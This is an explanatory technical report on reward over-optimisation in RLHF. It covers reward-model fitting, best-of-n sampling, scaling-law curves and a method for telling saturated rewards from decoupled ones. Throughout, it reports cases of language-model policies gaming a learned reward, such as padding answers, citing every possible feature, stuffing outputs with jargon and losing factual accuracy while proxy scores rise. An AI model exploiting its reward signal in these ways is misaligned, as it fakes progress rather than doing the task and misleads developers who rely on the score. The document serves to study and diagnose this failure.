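# Saturated value or decoupled signal: how to tell why optimising a learned reward stops helping

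## How a learned reward is trained and optimised

After pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a language model may continue a question instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which correctly completed a sentence about the US president in 2006 and then went on to gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers correct this in a later stage, post-training, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

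Training uses a reward model because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. A person has to check carefully whether a response is helpful or accurate, and as OpenAI explains in a post on the mathematics of the problem, doing this for every response in training is too slow and expensive. The reward model instead predicts what the person would have preferred. Its score is the signal, or proxy reward, and the quality that the score should track is the true value, or gold reward.

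### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is a set of preference pairs. An annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. To turn these picks into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two scores:

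P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, a two-point lead to 88% and a four-point lead to 98%. To build the reward model, developers take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and train it to minimise −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Lambert notes that most teams go through the data only once, because the model overfits if they repeat it.

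The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and adding five points to both leaves the predicted preference unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing how well the model fits the training data. A score of 3 for an answer about tax and a score of 1 for a poem therefore do not show that the tax answer is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that comparing scores across whole subject areas likewise has no basis if no annotator ever compared responses across them. This restriction comes from how developers collect the data. They usually compare responses only within a prompt, so nothing in the loss fixes the level of the scores from one prompt to the next. The Bradley-Terry model also allows comparisons between responses to different prompts,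 and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that these can make the annotations better.

The average score over a fixed set of prompts can still show progress during training, because subtracting the starting score cancels each prompt's unknown constant. Comparing different reward models requires further adjustment of their scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifted every reward model so that the starting policy scored zero on average, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) rescaled all of its reward models against one common pool of responses.

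The score gap between two responses measures how reliably one wins, not how much better it is. If every annotator notices a small improvement, the improved response wins nearly every comparison and gets a much higher score. When Meta trained Llama 2, it tried to restore some of the missing information by adding a margin to the loss that reflected how far apart the annotators' ratings were. Lambert reports that most reward models use the plain loss, without this margin.

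### Choosing the best of n

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy. It draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n makes the selection stricter and so increases the optimisation pressure.

To put pressure on a common scale, researchers use the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For each response that the optimised policy gives, take the log of the ratio between its probability now and its probability before, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n there is a well-known formula:

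KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy can be derived from ranks. Each possible response has a percentile u in the starting policy's score distribution, so a single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so the winner's density at u is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the log of that density over winners, which is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and about 4.5 for n = 256.

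*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although Gao and colleagues, like much of the literature, treat it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most return the good output every time, which is log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The argument about ranks fails here because the same output is drawn repeatedly. The formula is close to the truth for long free-form answers, where an exact repeat is very unlikely, but it can badly overstate the optimisation pressure for one-word or multiple-choice answers.

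Best-of-n takes little compute to study, because one batch of samples serves for every smaller n. Wang and colleagues drew 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and could compute the expected result for any n up to 256 without sampling again. But it is hard to get far from the original model with best-of-n, because doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats. OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 responses per prompt. Its reinforcement learning runs on tasks such as summarisation had gone that far before true value began to fall.

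### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's own weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left unchecked it can carry the policy into repeated text or nonsense that happens to score well, so the standard objective charges for distance:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, and β the price of each nat. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

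π*(y|x) = π_start(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. In Lambert's derivation, dividing the objective by −β gives the KL divergence between the policy and the reweighted distribution on the right, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the reweighted distribution is the optimum.

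The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the starting policy by an exponential of its score, then normalises. If the starting policy gives two responses equally often and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and 148 times as often at β = 0.2. As in the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, here because Z(x) cancels it. The formula uses only the signal, so a response that the reward model overrates by one point gets the same boost as a response that deserves the point.

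In practice, training only approaches this optimum. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses and makes tokens more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and less likely if they led to less. It clips each update so that no single step moves the policy far. A second network, the critic, provides the expected reward by predicting at each token how much reward is still to come. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic and compares each response with others to the same prompt, subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

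The KL penalty has become less common. Lambert observes that many teams switch it off when training models to reason, and Gao and colleagues set its coefficient β to zero in most of their experiments. In such runs, KL only measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and does not keep it close.

### A large model in the human's place

Whether a higher signal brings higher true value has to be tested empirically, and testing it with people is expensive. Gao and colleagues explain that the effects are small, the curves need many points, and each point needs many human labels. They therefore used a reward model in place of human labellers.

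"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true value of a response. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The paper used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for validation. It then optimised a policy against a proxy, which served as the reward model does in ordinary RLHF, and scored the results with the gold model. Because measuring true value took only one pass through a network, the paper could track it from the start of optimisation to well past its peak.

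Researchers still work this way. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model for its smaller policies. For the larger ones it uses GPT-4.1 Nano, because the gold model has to be more capable than the proxy.

This setup leaves out the inconsistency of human annotators, because the gold model always labels the higher-scoring answer as better. The gold model also has blind spots, and a proxy trained on its labels may inherit them. Both scores would then rise together without any improvement a person could see. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging two gold models and checking them against judges from unrelated model families. The judges' preferences matched the gold score on 85% to 87% of pairs, which is enough to trust a large difference between policies but is weaker support for fine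 distinctions between two good answers.

### Rubric rewards

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often skip the reward model because a program can check the final answer or run the tests. Medical advice and scientific explanation have no such check, and rubric rewards are meant to approximate one. Each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, and an AI judge decides whether the response meets each criterion.

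In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a reference answer for each prompt and had it write 7 to 20 criteria. In the version with explicit weights, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The reward was the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. With two essential criteria, one important and one optional, a response that misses only the important one scores 2.3/3.0, or 0.77. They trained with GRPO on 16 responses per prompt.

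The best variant, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single overall rating, beat a judge with no rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, which contains clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which contains multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond figure is safer to rely on because the questions have known right answers. The HealthBench gain may partly reflect the judge's biases, since GPT-4o mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the HealthBench answers.

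A rubric score can mislead because the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured judging errors against a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and most of its errors were criteria it marked as met but the panel did not. A larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 92% agreement in both fields, but it costs much more to run. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), earlier work treats the choice of judge as a fixed implementation detail and usually uses a single model.

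### When the score climbs and nothing improves

Wang and colleagues trained small policies from the Qwen and Llama families for 600 steps against reward models of similar size. The signal rose steadily. The gold score rose with it at first and then stopped rising, at step 370 in one run, after which training increased almost nothing but the signal. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in signal had no matching gain in gold score, depending on the pairing of policy and reward model.

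Those percentages would look the same whether the policy had become about as good as the gold model could recognise or had found ways to score well without being good, so they don't show why the gold score stopped rising. A separate test, in which the researchers asked the policies simple factual questions, points to a cause. The Llama policy answered 35% correctly before training and 2% after training against the Llama reward model, when it mostly explained how one might look the answer up. The prompts behind the gold curve were ordinary chat requests, which seldom exposed this problem, so the curve levelled off while the policy was losing an ability users would have missed at once.

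The literature uses the same terms (over-optimisation, reward hacking, Goodhart's law) whatever the reason that optimising a learned reward stops helping. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, draws a single schematic curve on which true preference "eventually saturates or decreases" as the learned reward keeps rising. "Saturates" here describes only the shape of the curve, and two different causes can make it flatten. Under saturation, the learned reward still ranks responses correctly, but further improvements are worth little. Under decoupling, the learned reward rises through features that have no true value, although better responses exist.

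Saturation and decoupling call for different actions. If the reward has saturated, it is sensible to stop training and use the computing time for another task. A new round of annotation or a larger reward model would waste money, since little improvement remains. If the signal has decoupled, stopping limits the damage but forgoes better responses that the policy could still learn, and continuing may make the policy worse. The money is then better spent on improving the reward. Both can happen in one run, with easy prompts saturated and hard ones decoupled, and an average over all prompts will then hide the ones where a better reward could still help.

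## Defining the two failures so that a measurement can separate them

Saturation and decoupling can both make true value level off, but three quantities distinguish them. The first is the slope of the value-at-score curve, which is how much the average true value of responses rises as their score rises. The second is how much that curve shifts as the policy changes during training. The third is headroom, the extra true value gained by choosing responses for their true value instead of their score.

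A reward has saturated if the curve of true value against reward score is nearly flat at the scores the policy now reaches, has not dropped during training, and leaves almost no headroom. A reward has decoupled if substantial headroom remains but a rising score no longer raises true value, because the curve is flat, slopes down or has dropped. Neither label applies while a rising score still raises true value, however much headroom there is.

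Other papers use these words differently. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) says that training reward and held-out reward "co-saturate" in a healthy run, meaning they level off at the same rate, and treats reward hacking as the breakdown of that pattern. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, calls gains in the learned reward "statistically decoupled" from gains in true reward because the two were almost uncorrelated. A correlation near zero is consistent with both decoupling, as this report defines it, and saturation.

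### A curve that best-of-n cannot move

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the value-at-score curve as G(s), the expected true value of a response given that its score is s. To estimate it, an evaluator samples many responses to a prompt, groups them by score and averages the true values in each group. The policy's mean true value is then

mean true value = Σ P(score = s) · G(s)

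Best-of-n changes only the first factor. It selects on score alone, so among responses that score 2, it cannot favour the good ones over the bad. A winner with a score of 2 is therefore worth the same on average as any other response with that score. Raising n moves the selection along the curve without changing the curve.

Best-of-n can therefore lose true value only if the curve slopes down somewhere, as Gui and colleagues prove. An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the best score so far, so any change moves the selection to a higher score. If the curve never falls as the score rises, that move cannot lower the average true value.

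A curve of true value against score that falls at high scores is enough for decoupling, even if the curve itself never changes during optimisation. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a model with five possible outputs, whose true values in order of increasing score are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The starting policy averages 0.31. Best-of-n raises the average to about 0.68, but it then falls towards 0.10 as n grows, because the highest-scoring output is worth only 0.1. The output worth 0.9 makes up 16% of the starting policy's responses, so there was plenty of room to improve throughout.

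Raw scores are not comparable between prompts, which can distort a curve averaged over many of them. Best-of-4 might reach a score of 2 mostly on easy prompts and best-of-64 mostly on hard ones. The average true value at that score would then change with n, even though no single prompt's curve had moved. Gui and colleagues replace the score with the response's percentile among responses to the same prompt. The winner's percentile has the same distribution for every prompt, so the averaged curve does not shift in this way. Percentiles also remove the arbitrary scale of the scores. Doubling every score would halve the slope of the raw curve and make a useful reward look closer to saturation.

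### Headroom, and why it proves little alone

For best-of-n, headroom is the average true value of the best of the n responses minus the average true value of the highest-scoring one. When responses are either right or wrong, headroom is the share of problems with at least one correct response among those sampled, minus the share on which the selected response is correct. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this difference the generation-verification gap.

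Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, measured how much selecting among responses could gain over taking the first one. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, a model's first solution was correct 72.33% of the time, and at least one of five was correct 84.07% of the time, a gap of 11.74 points. Selecting with the tests supplied with each problem recovered 8.14 of those points, leaving 3.60, while selecting with tests written by a model recovered only 2.70, leaving 9.04. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the whole gap was 3.03 points, so even a perfect selector could have gained little.

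Headroom usually depends on n. If true value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of n responses lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean for large n, according to a bound in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated selection with a signal whose correlation with true value was 0.5. At n = 4,096, the signal achieved 50.2% of the gain that a perfect signal would have. The shortfall grew with n, but every increase in n still raised the gain.

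In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Stuart Armstrong explains why a shortfall of this kind is unremarkable. He separates two claims that people often merge under Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If V is the true goal and U is the proxy, the first claim is that maximising U raises V by less than maximising V would, which is a tautology. The second is that under strong optimisation of U, V rises more and more slowly and eventually falls. Armstrong constructs a goal for which the second claim is false, V′ = 2U − V. As long as U and V agree, V′ agrees with both. But if U reaches 10 while V reaches only 6, V′ is 14, so someone whose true goal was V′ would find that optimising the proxy worked better than expected.

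Commenters on the post objected that V′ is a cheat because its definition includes U. In practice people pick a proxy because they cannot measure the goal, and a correlation seen in ordinary circumstances is no reason to expect one in extreme circumstances. This is a fair reason to expect declines. It doesn't make them automatic, and Gao and colleagues describe a case with a shortfall and no decline. Suppose the score equals the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

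Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

points of true value. With equal variances that is half a point, at low scores and high scores alike. Optimisation always delivers less than the score promises, but it never does harm. The gold scores in their experiments did fall, so they concluded that this kind of noise could not be the only error.

Finding headroom therefore shows only that the reward is imperfect. To diagnose decoupling, an evaluator must also show that raising the score no longer helps.

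### Two worlds with the same curve

The slope is just as inconclusive without headroom. For example, suppose a reward model gives whole-number scores from 0 to 3, and the starting policy behaves as follows.

| Score | Share of responses | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1 |

In world A, every response with a score of 3 is worth 1. In world B, half are worth 2 and half are worth 0, so the average is also 1. Below a score of 3, the two worlds are identical, and every response is worth the mean for its score.

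For n = 16, the winner scores 1 or less only if all sixteen draws do, which has probability 0.9^16 = 0.185. It scores 2 or less with probability 0.99^16 = 0.851. The winner therefore scores 1 in about 18.5% of cases, 2 in 66.6% and 3 in 14.9%. Its mean score is 1.96 and its mean true value is 0.185 × 0.8 + 0.666 + 0.149 = 0.96. The same calculation for other values of n gives the second and third columns below. The last two columns show the result with a corrected scorer, which ranks responses by true value.

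| n | Mean score | Mean true value, A and B | Corrected scorer, A | Corrected scorer, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 1.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 64 | 2.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| 256 | 2.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.72 |

In both worlds, the score rises by almost a full point between n = 16 and n = 256 while true value rises by 0.04, so no plot of average score against average true value can tell the two worlds apart.

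The corrected scorer does separate them. In world A it gains nothing, because no response is worth more than 1, so the original reward has saturated. In world B, each draw has a 0.005 chance of being worth 2. The chance that none of 256 draws is worth 2 is 0.995^256 = 0.277, and in that case the best available response is almost certainly worth 1. The corrected scorer therefore averages 0.723 × 2 + 0.277 × 1 = 1.72, and headroom is 0.72. The original reward has decoupled, because whatever raises a response's reward from 2 to 3 has no connection with true value, and selecting by it is as likely to return a worthless response as an excellent one.

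An evaluator who measured headroom in world B at n = 4 would find only about 0.01, because excellent responses are so rare that four draws seldom include one. The evaluator might then wrongly conclude that world B was saturated. Gui and colleagues prove a similar limit for the curve itself. If two curves differ only in the top 1% of responses, their best-of-4 results can differ by at most 4% of the range of true values. Evaluators should therefore measure headroom at the n they intend to use.

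World B doesn't require a trick that the policy has discovered. A shortage of preference data can have the same effect, since a reward model that has seen few comparisons has little basis for ranking the best responses. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true value:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

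K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true value, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. In this theory, the plateau comes from missing information, and better responses exist than those reached at the plateau. More annotation would raise the limit, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by about 41%.

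### How reinforcement learning moves the curve

Reinforcement learning can produce responses that the starting policy practically never would. "Never" would be too strong, because, as Wahi points out, a language model normally gives every finite text some probability. Suppose the starting policy gives a response once in a billion attempts, and that response scores four points more than the usual one. Best-of-256 would sample it on about one prompt in four million. The optimal policy for the penalised objective in the previous section, with β = 0.2, multiplies its odds relative to the usual response by e^20, or about 485 million, and would give it about a third of the time.

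That optimal policy would preserve the proportions among responses with the same score, because it gives them all the same boost. It would only reach parts of the curve that nobody had measured. Actual training can also change the proportions, because it updates shared weights from a limited number of samples, and features common to the high-scoring samples become more likely. If padded answers and well-argued answers both score 3 but padding is easier to learn, padded answers will become a larger share of the answers that score 3, and the average true value at that score will drop.

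The change in mean true value splits into two parts:

Σ [P_new(s) − P_old(s)] · G_old(s) + Σ P_new(s) · [G_new(s) − G_old(s)]

The first sum is the gain from moving along the old curve, and the second is the effect of changes in the curve itself. Suppose that in world A, training produces a policy that scores 3 on 60% of prompts and 2 on the rest. Under the old curve, its mean true value would be 1.00, which is 0.58 above the starting policy. But if the new responses that score 3 have a mean true value of only 0.5, the second sum is 0.6 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.30, and the policy's mean true value is 0.70. Best-of-n on the starting policy cannot reveal this loss at any n. To find it, an evaluator has to judge responses from the new policy and compare them with old responses that had the same score on the same prompts.

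Theory gives a reason to expect such losses. Developers fit the reward model to responses from the starting policy. If the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, the version that best fits those responses will differ from the version that best fits a later policy's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the resulting error remains even with unlimited training data from the starting policy.

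*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) shows the process in an experiment where the true value can be computed. The experiment used sets of rules that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. A program could grade each explanation exactly by checking all 124,416 possible combinations of features. One of the training signals rewarded explanations whose cited features were sufficient to settle the decision, and did not penalise citing irrelevant features.

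The model learned to cite almost every feature. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, outside the range seen at the start of training. In the first run, the signal ended at 0.940 on held-out cases while true value fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training the same starting model on the exact grade instead raised true value to 0.871 on average, so better explanations were possible and the diagnosis is decoupling. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software and models. Training on the faulty signal did worse than training on the exact one in all ten repeat runs, but the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

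The curve doesn't have to drop. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n at equal average proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a lower gold score at first but a higher peak later. If the curve had been straight and fixed, the two methods would have had the same gold score at every average proxy score, so it must have been bent, or moved, or both. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy throughout 100 training steps. That is encouraging, although 100 steps is short compared with the runs by Wang and colleagues.

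Even a large gap between the signal and true value is harmless if the signal still ranks outputs correctly. Arunkumar and colleagues also trained against a checker with one rule missing. At the end of two runs, its scores were only 0.619 and 0.458, but true value had reached 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as with the exact grade. The checker scored the explanations too low but still ranked them mostly correctly.

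### How a saturated feature becomes a decoupled score

One failure can turn into the other, and answer length is the simplest example. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model trained on answers where the longer one is always better. The model learns to score longer answers higher, and keeps doing so after the extra words stop helping.

Suppose an answer is worth one point for every 100 words up to 300, plus two points if it is correct. The reward model scores answers the same way, except that it keeps adding a point for every 100 words beyond 300. For answers of up to 300 words, the score equals the true value. A correct 300-word answer scores 5 and is worth 5, while an incorrect 600-word answer scores 6 but is worth 3.

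Beyond 300 words, the value of length has saturated. If every answer were already correct, the value of a higher score would have saturated too, because longer answers would raise the score and change nothing else. But when some answers are still wrong, optimisation favours padding them over correcting them, because adding 300 words earns three points and correcting the answer earns two. The score has then decoupled from answer quality because the value of length has saturated. The reward model made no errors on answers of the length it was trained on, so it would have scored perfectly on a test of similar answers.

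In *Better Call Reward*, training pushed the model towards legal citations and jargon until its outputs reached the maximum permitted length. The learned reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Once a policy reaches such a limit, the learned reward may level off too, and the training log can then look like that of a run that has finished learning.

### Four look-alikes

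An evaluator ceiling can make a reward look saturated even when higher scores still mean better responses. Suppose responses with a score of 3 are really worth 1.5, but the judge standing in for true value can't distinguish between values above 1. The measured curve is then the same as in world A. Measured headroom is also zero, because it comes from the same judge. More ratings from this judge would only make the wrong answer more precise, so the check needs a different judge that can distinguish between those values.

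A policy also shows no headroom when it cannot produce better responses, even if better ones exist elsewhere. In Hu's experiment, all five answers were identical on 87.54% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, so no selection method could improve the results on those questions. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) concludes more generally that a stronger verifier can approach the limit set by the available responses, but only new responses can raise it. One way to check is to add responses from a stronger model or a human expert. If these are better and the reward model scores them higher, the reward is sound and the policy is the bottleneck. If it scores them lower instead, training against this reward would steer the policy away from the better responses.

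Training with GRPO stops once every response in a group gets the maximum score, because GRPO learns only from score differences within a group. Arunkumar and colleagues saw this with a signal that scored only whether the model had named the right decision. The signal hit 1.000 almost immediately, 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning, and true value ended at 0.714, compared with the 0.871 reached by training on the exact grade. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calls this "reward saturation", although it differs from saturation as defined here, in which the score keeps rising. In its experiments, adding deliberately constructed wrong responses to a group restored the score differences and let the model learn again.

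A fault in the evaluation can look like decoupling. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes runs in which the reward rises and the evaluation score falls because training and evaluation format the prompt differently. The policy may be improving on its training prompts and doing worse only because the evaluation format is unfamiliar. The guide recommends using the same formatting code for both, which takes far less work than rebuilding a reward model that was not at fault.

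## Reading the curve of true value against optimisation pressure

Most published evidence on over-optimisation is a curve of true value against optimisation pressure. If true value falls as pressure grows, saturation cannot be the whole explanation, but if it levels off, the cause could be either saturation or decoupling. Fitting a formula to the curve can lead readers to conclude more than the data support.

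### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues made the founding measurement, with the gold model and proxies described earlier. They plotted the gold score against d = √KL. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the policy, so its square root behaves like a distance. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, their curves followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

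reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α governs how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the curve bends down. Each method has its own α and β, which can also vary with the reward model.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then sampled up to 60,000 responses per prompt, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the curve beyond the original range well. The reinforcement learning formula is more makeshift. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the resulting formula extrapolated much worse.

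Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, α/(2β), as the maximum gold score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β · exp(α/β − 1).

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at a gold score of 1.25, where d = 2.5 (6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400). The curve is very flat around that point. The gold score is 1.22 at both n = 256 and n = 10,000, so an evaluator with a measurement error of 0.03 would report a plateau over that whole range, although the formula never levels off. At n = 60,000 the gold score is still only 7% below its peak.

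The peak's position is also sensitive to the coefficients. Raising β from 0.2 to 0.25 moves the best-of-n peak from 6.25 nats to 4, and lowers the corresponding n from about 1,400 to about 150. In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so the same change moves it from about 2,980 nats to about 400. An estimated peak beyond the measured range is therefore unreliable.

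Those figures also show why coefficients from one method should not be used for the other. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare pressure between methods. KL worked well for comparisons within one method. For example, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL. With only two policy sizes, this is weak evidence that the peak depends mainly on the reward model.

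Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and best-of-30,000 returned one about potholes, with 0.55. The gold curve for this prompt therefore ends at its highest point, even though the right answer had been lost by best-of-100.

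### What α and β are supposed to mean

Gao and colleagues interpret α in terms of noise in the proxy. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. If it rises by 1.5 per unit of d and α is 1, a third of the early gain in score brings no gain in true value, because selection partly favours responses that the proxy overrates by chance. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the formula in the previous section implies that its variance is half that of the true value.

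They attribute β mostly to the reward model failing outside its training distribution. As optimisation moves the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, the score becomes a less reliable measure of quality. The effect of reward model size is consistent with this explanation. In the reinforcement learning runs, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while the same α fit all sizes. Larger reward models therefore reduced the loss of gold score under heavy optimisation but did not make the gold score rise faster at the start.

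The argument for a second cause besides noise is that independent Gaussian noise cannot make the curve turn down. The previous section gave the case in which true value is normally distributed as well. Gui and colleagues extend it to any bounded distribution of true value. If the score is true value plus independent Gaussian noise, the slope of the value-at-score curve is

slope at score s = Var(true value among responses with score s) / Var(noise)

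A variance cannot be negative, so the curve never slopes down and best-of-n never loses true value.

Besides unfamiliar responses, a wide spread in the scores of incorrect responses can also explain a fall. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies tasks where a response is either right or wrong, and models the scores of correct and incorrect responses as two normal distributions. If correct responses have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the wider spread, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The difference in means matters most when n is small, but the difference in spread outweighs it as n grows, because the highest of many draws lies several standard deviations above the mean.

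The top incorrect score catches up with the top correct one at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, for correct (c) and incorrect (w) responses. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.2, n* is about 270,000. The noise here is Gaussian, but it is not independent of true value, because the reward model scores wrong answers more erratically than right ones. Heavy-tailed errors, in which enormous overestimates are not rare enough, can also turn the curve down. β therefore measures how much the curve bends, and identifying the cause takes separate evidence.

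### Why the formula must be able to level off

If β is positive, both formulas eventually fall. The best-of-n formula returns to zero at d = α/β and then keeps falling without limit, and the reinforcement learning formula does the same from d = exp(α/β). The alternatives that Gao and colleagues report trying would also fall in the end. None of these formulas can describe a lasting plateau, so any of them fitted to a real plateau will still predict a decline.

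A fair test therefore includes a formula that can level off, such as R(d) = A(1 − e^(−d/c)), which rises towards A. The table compares the best-of-n formula (α = 1, β = 0.2) with this one (A = 1.59, c = 1.46).

| n | KL (nats) | Formula that falls | Formula that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
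| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 | 1.41 |

The two formulas differ by less than 0.03 for every n up to 256, a gap many evaluations could not detect, but by 0.25 at n = 60,000. A better fit at low pressure is therefore not enough to choose between them. An evaluator should fit both to the low-pressure data and then check which one better predicts held-out measurements at higher pressure.

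The usual reading of β can mislead in the same example. If the levelling curve is the true one and an evaluator has data only up to n = 256, fitting the best-of-n formula would give a β of about 0.2. An evaluator who read that as failure outside the training distribution would suspect a serious flaw in the reward model, although true value never falls in the example. A positive β is evidence of decoupling only if the data include a fall in true value.

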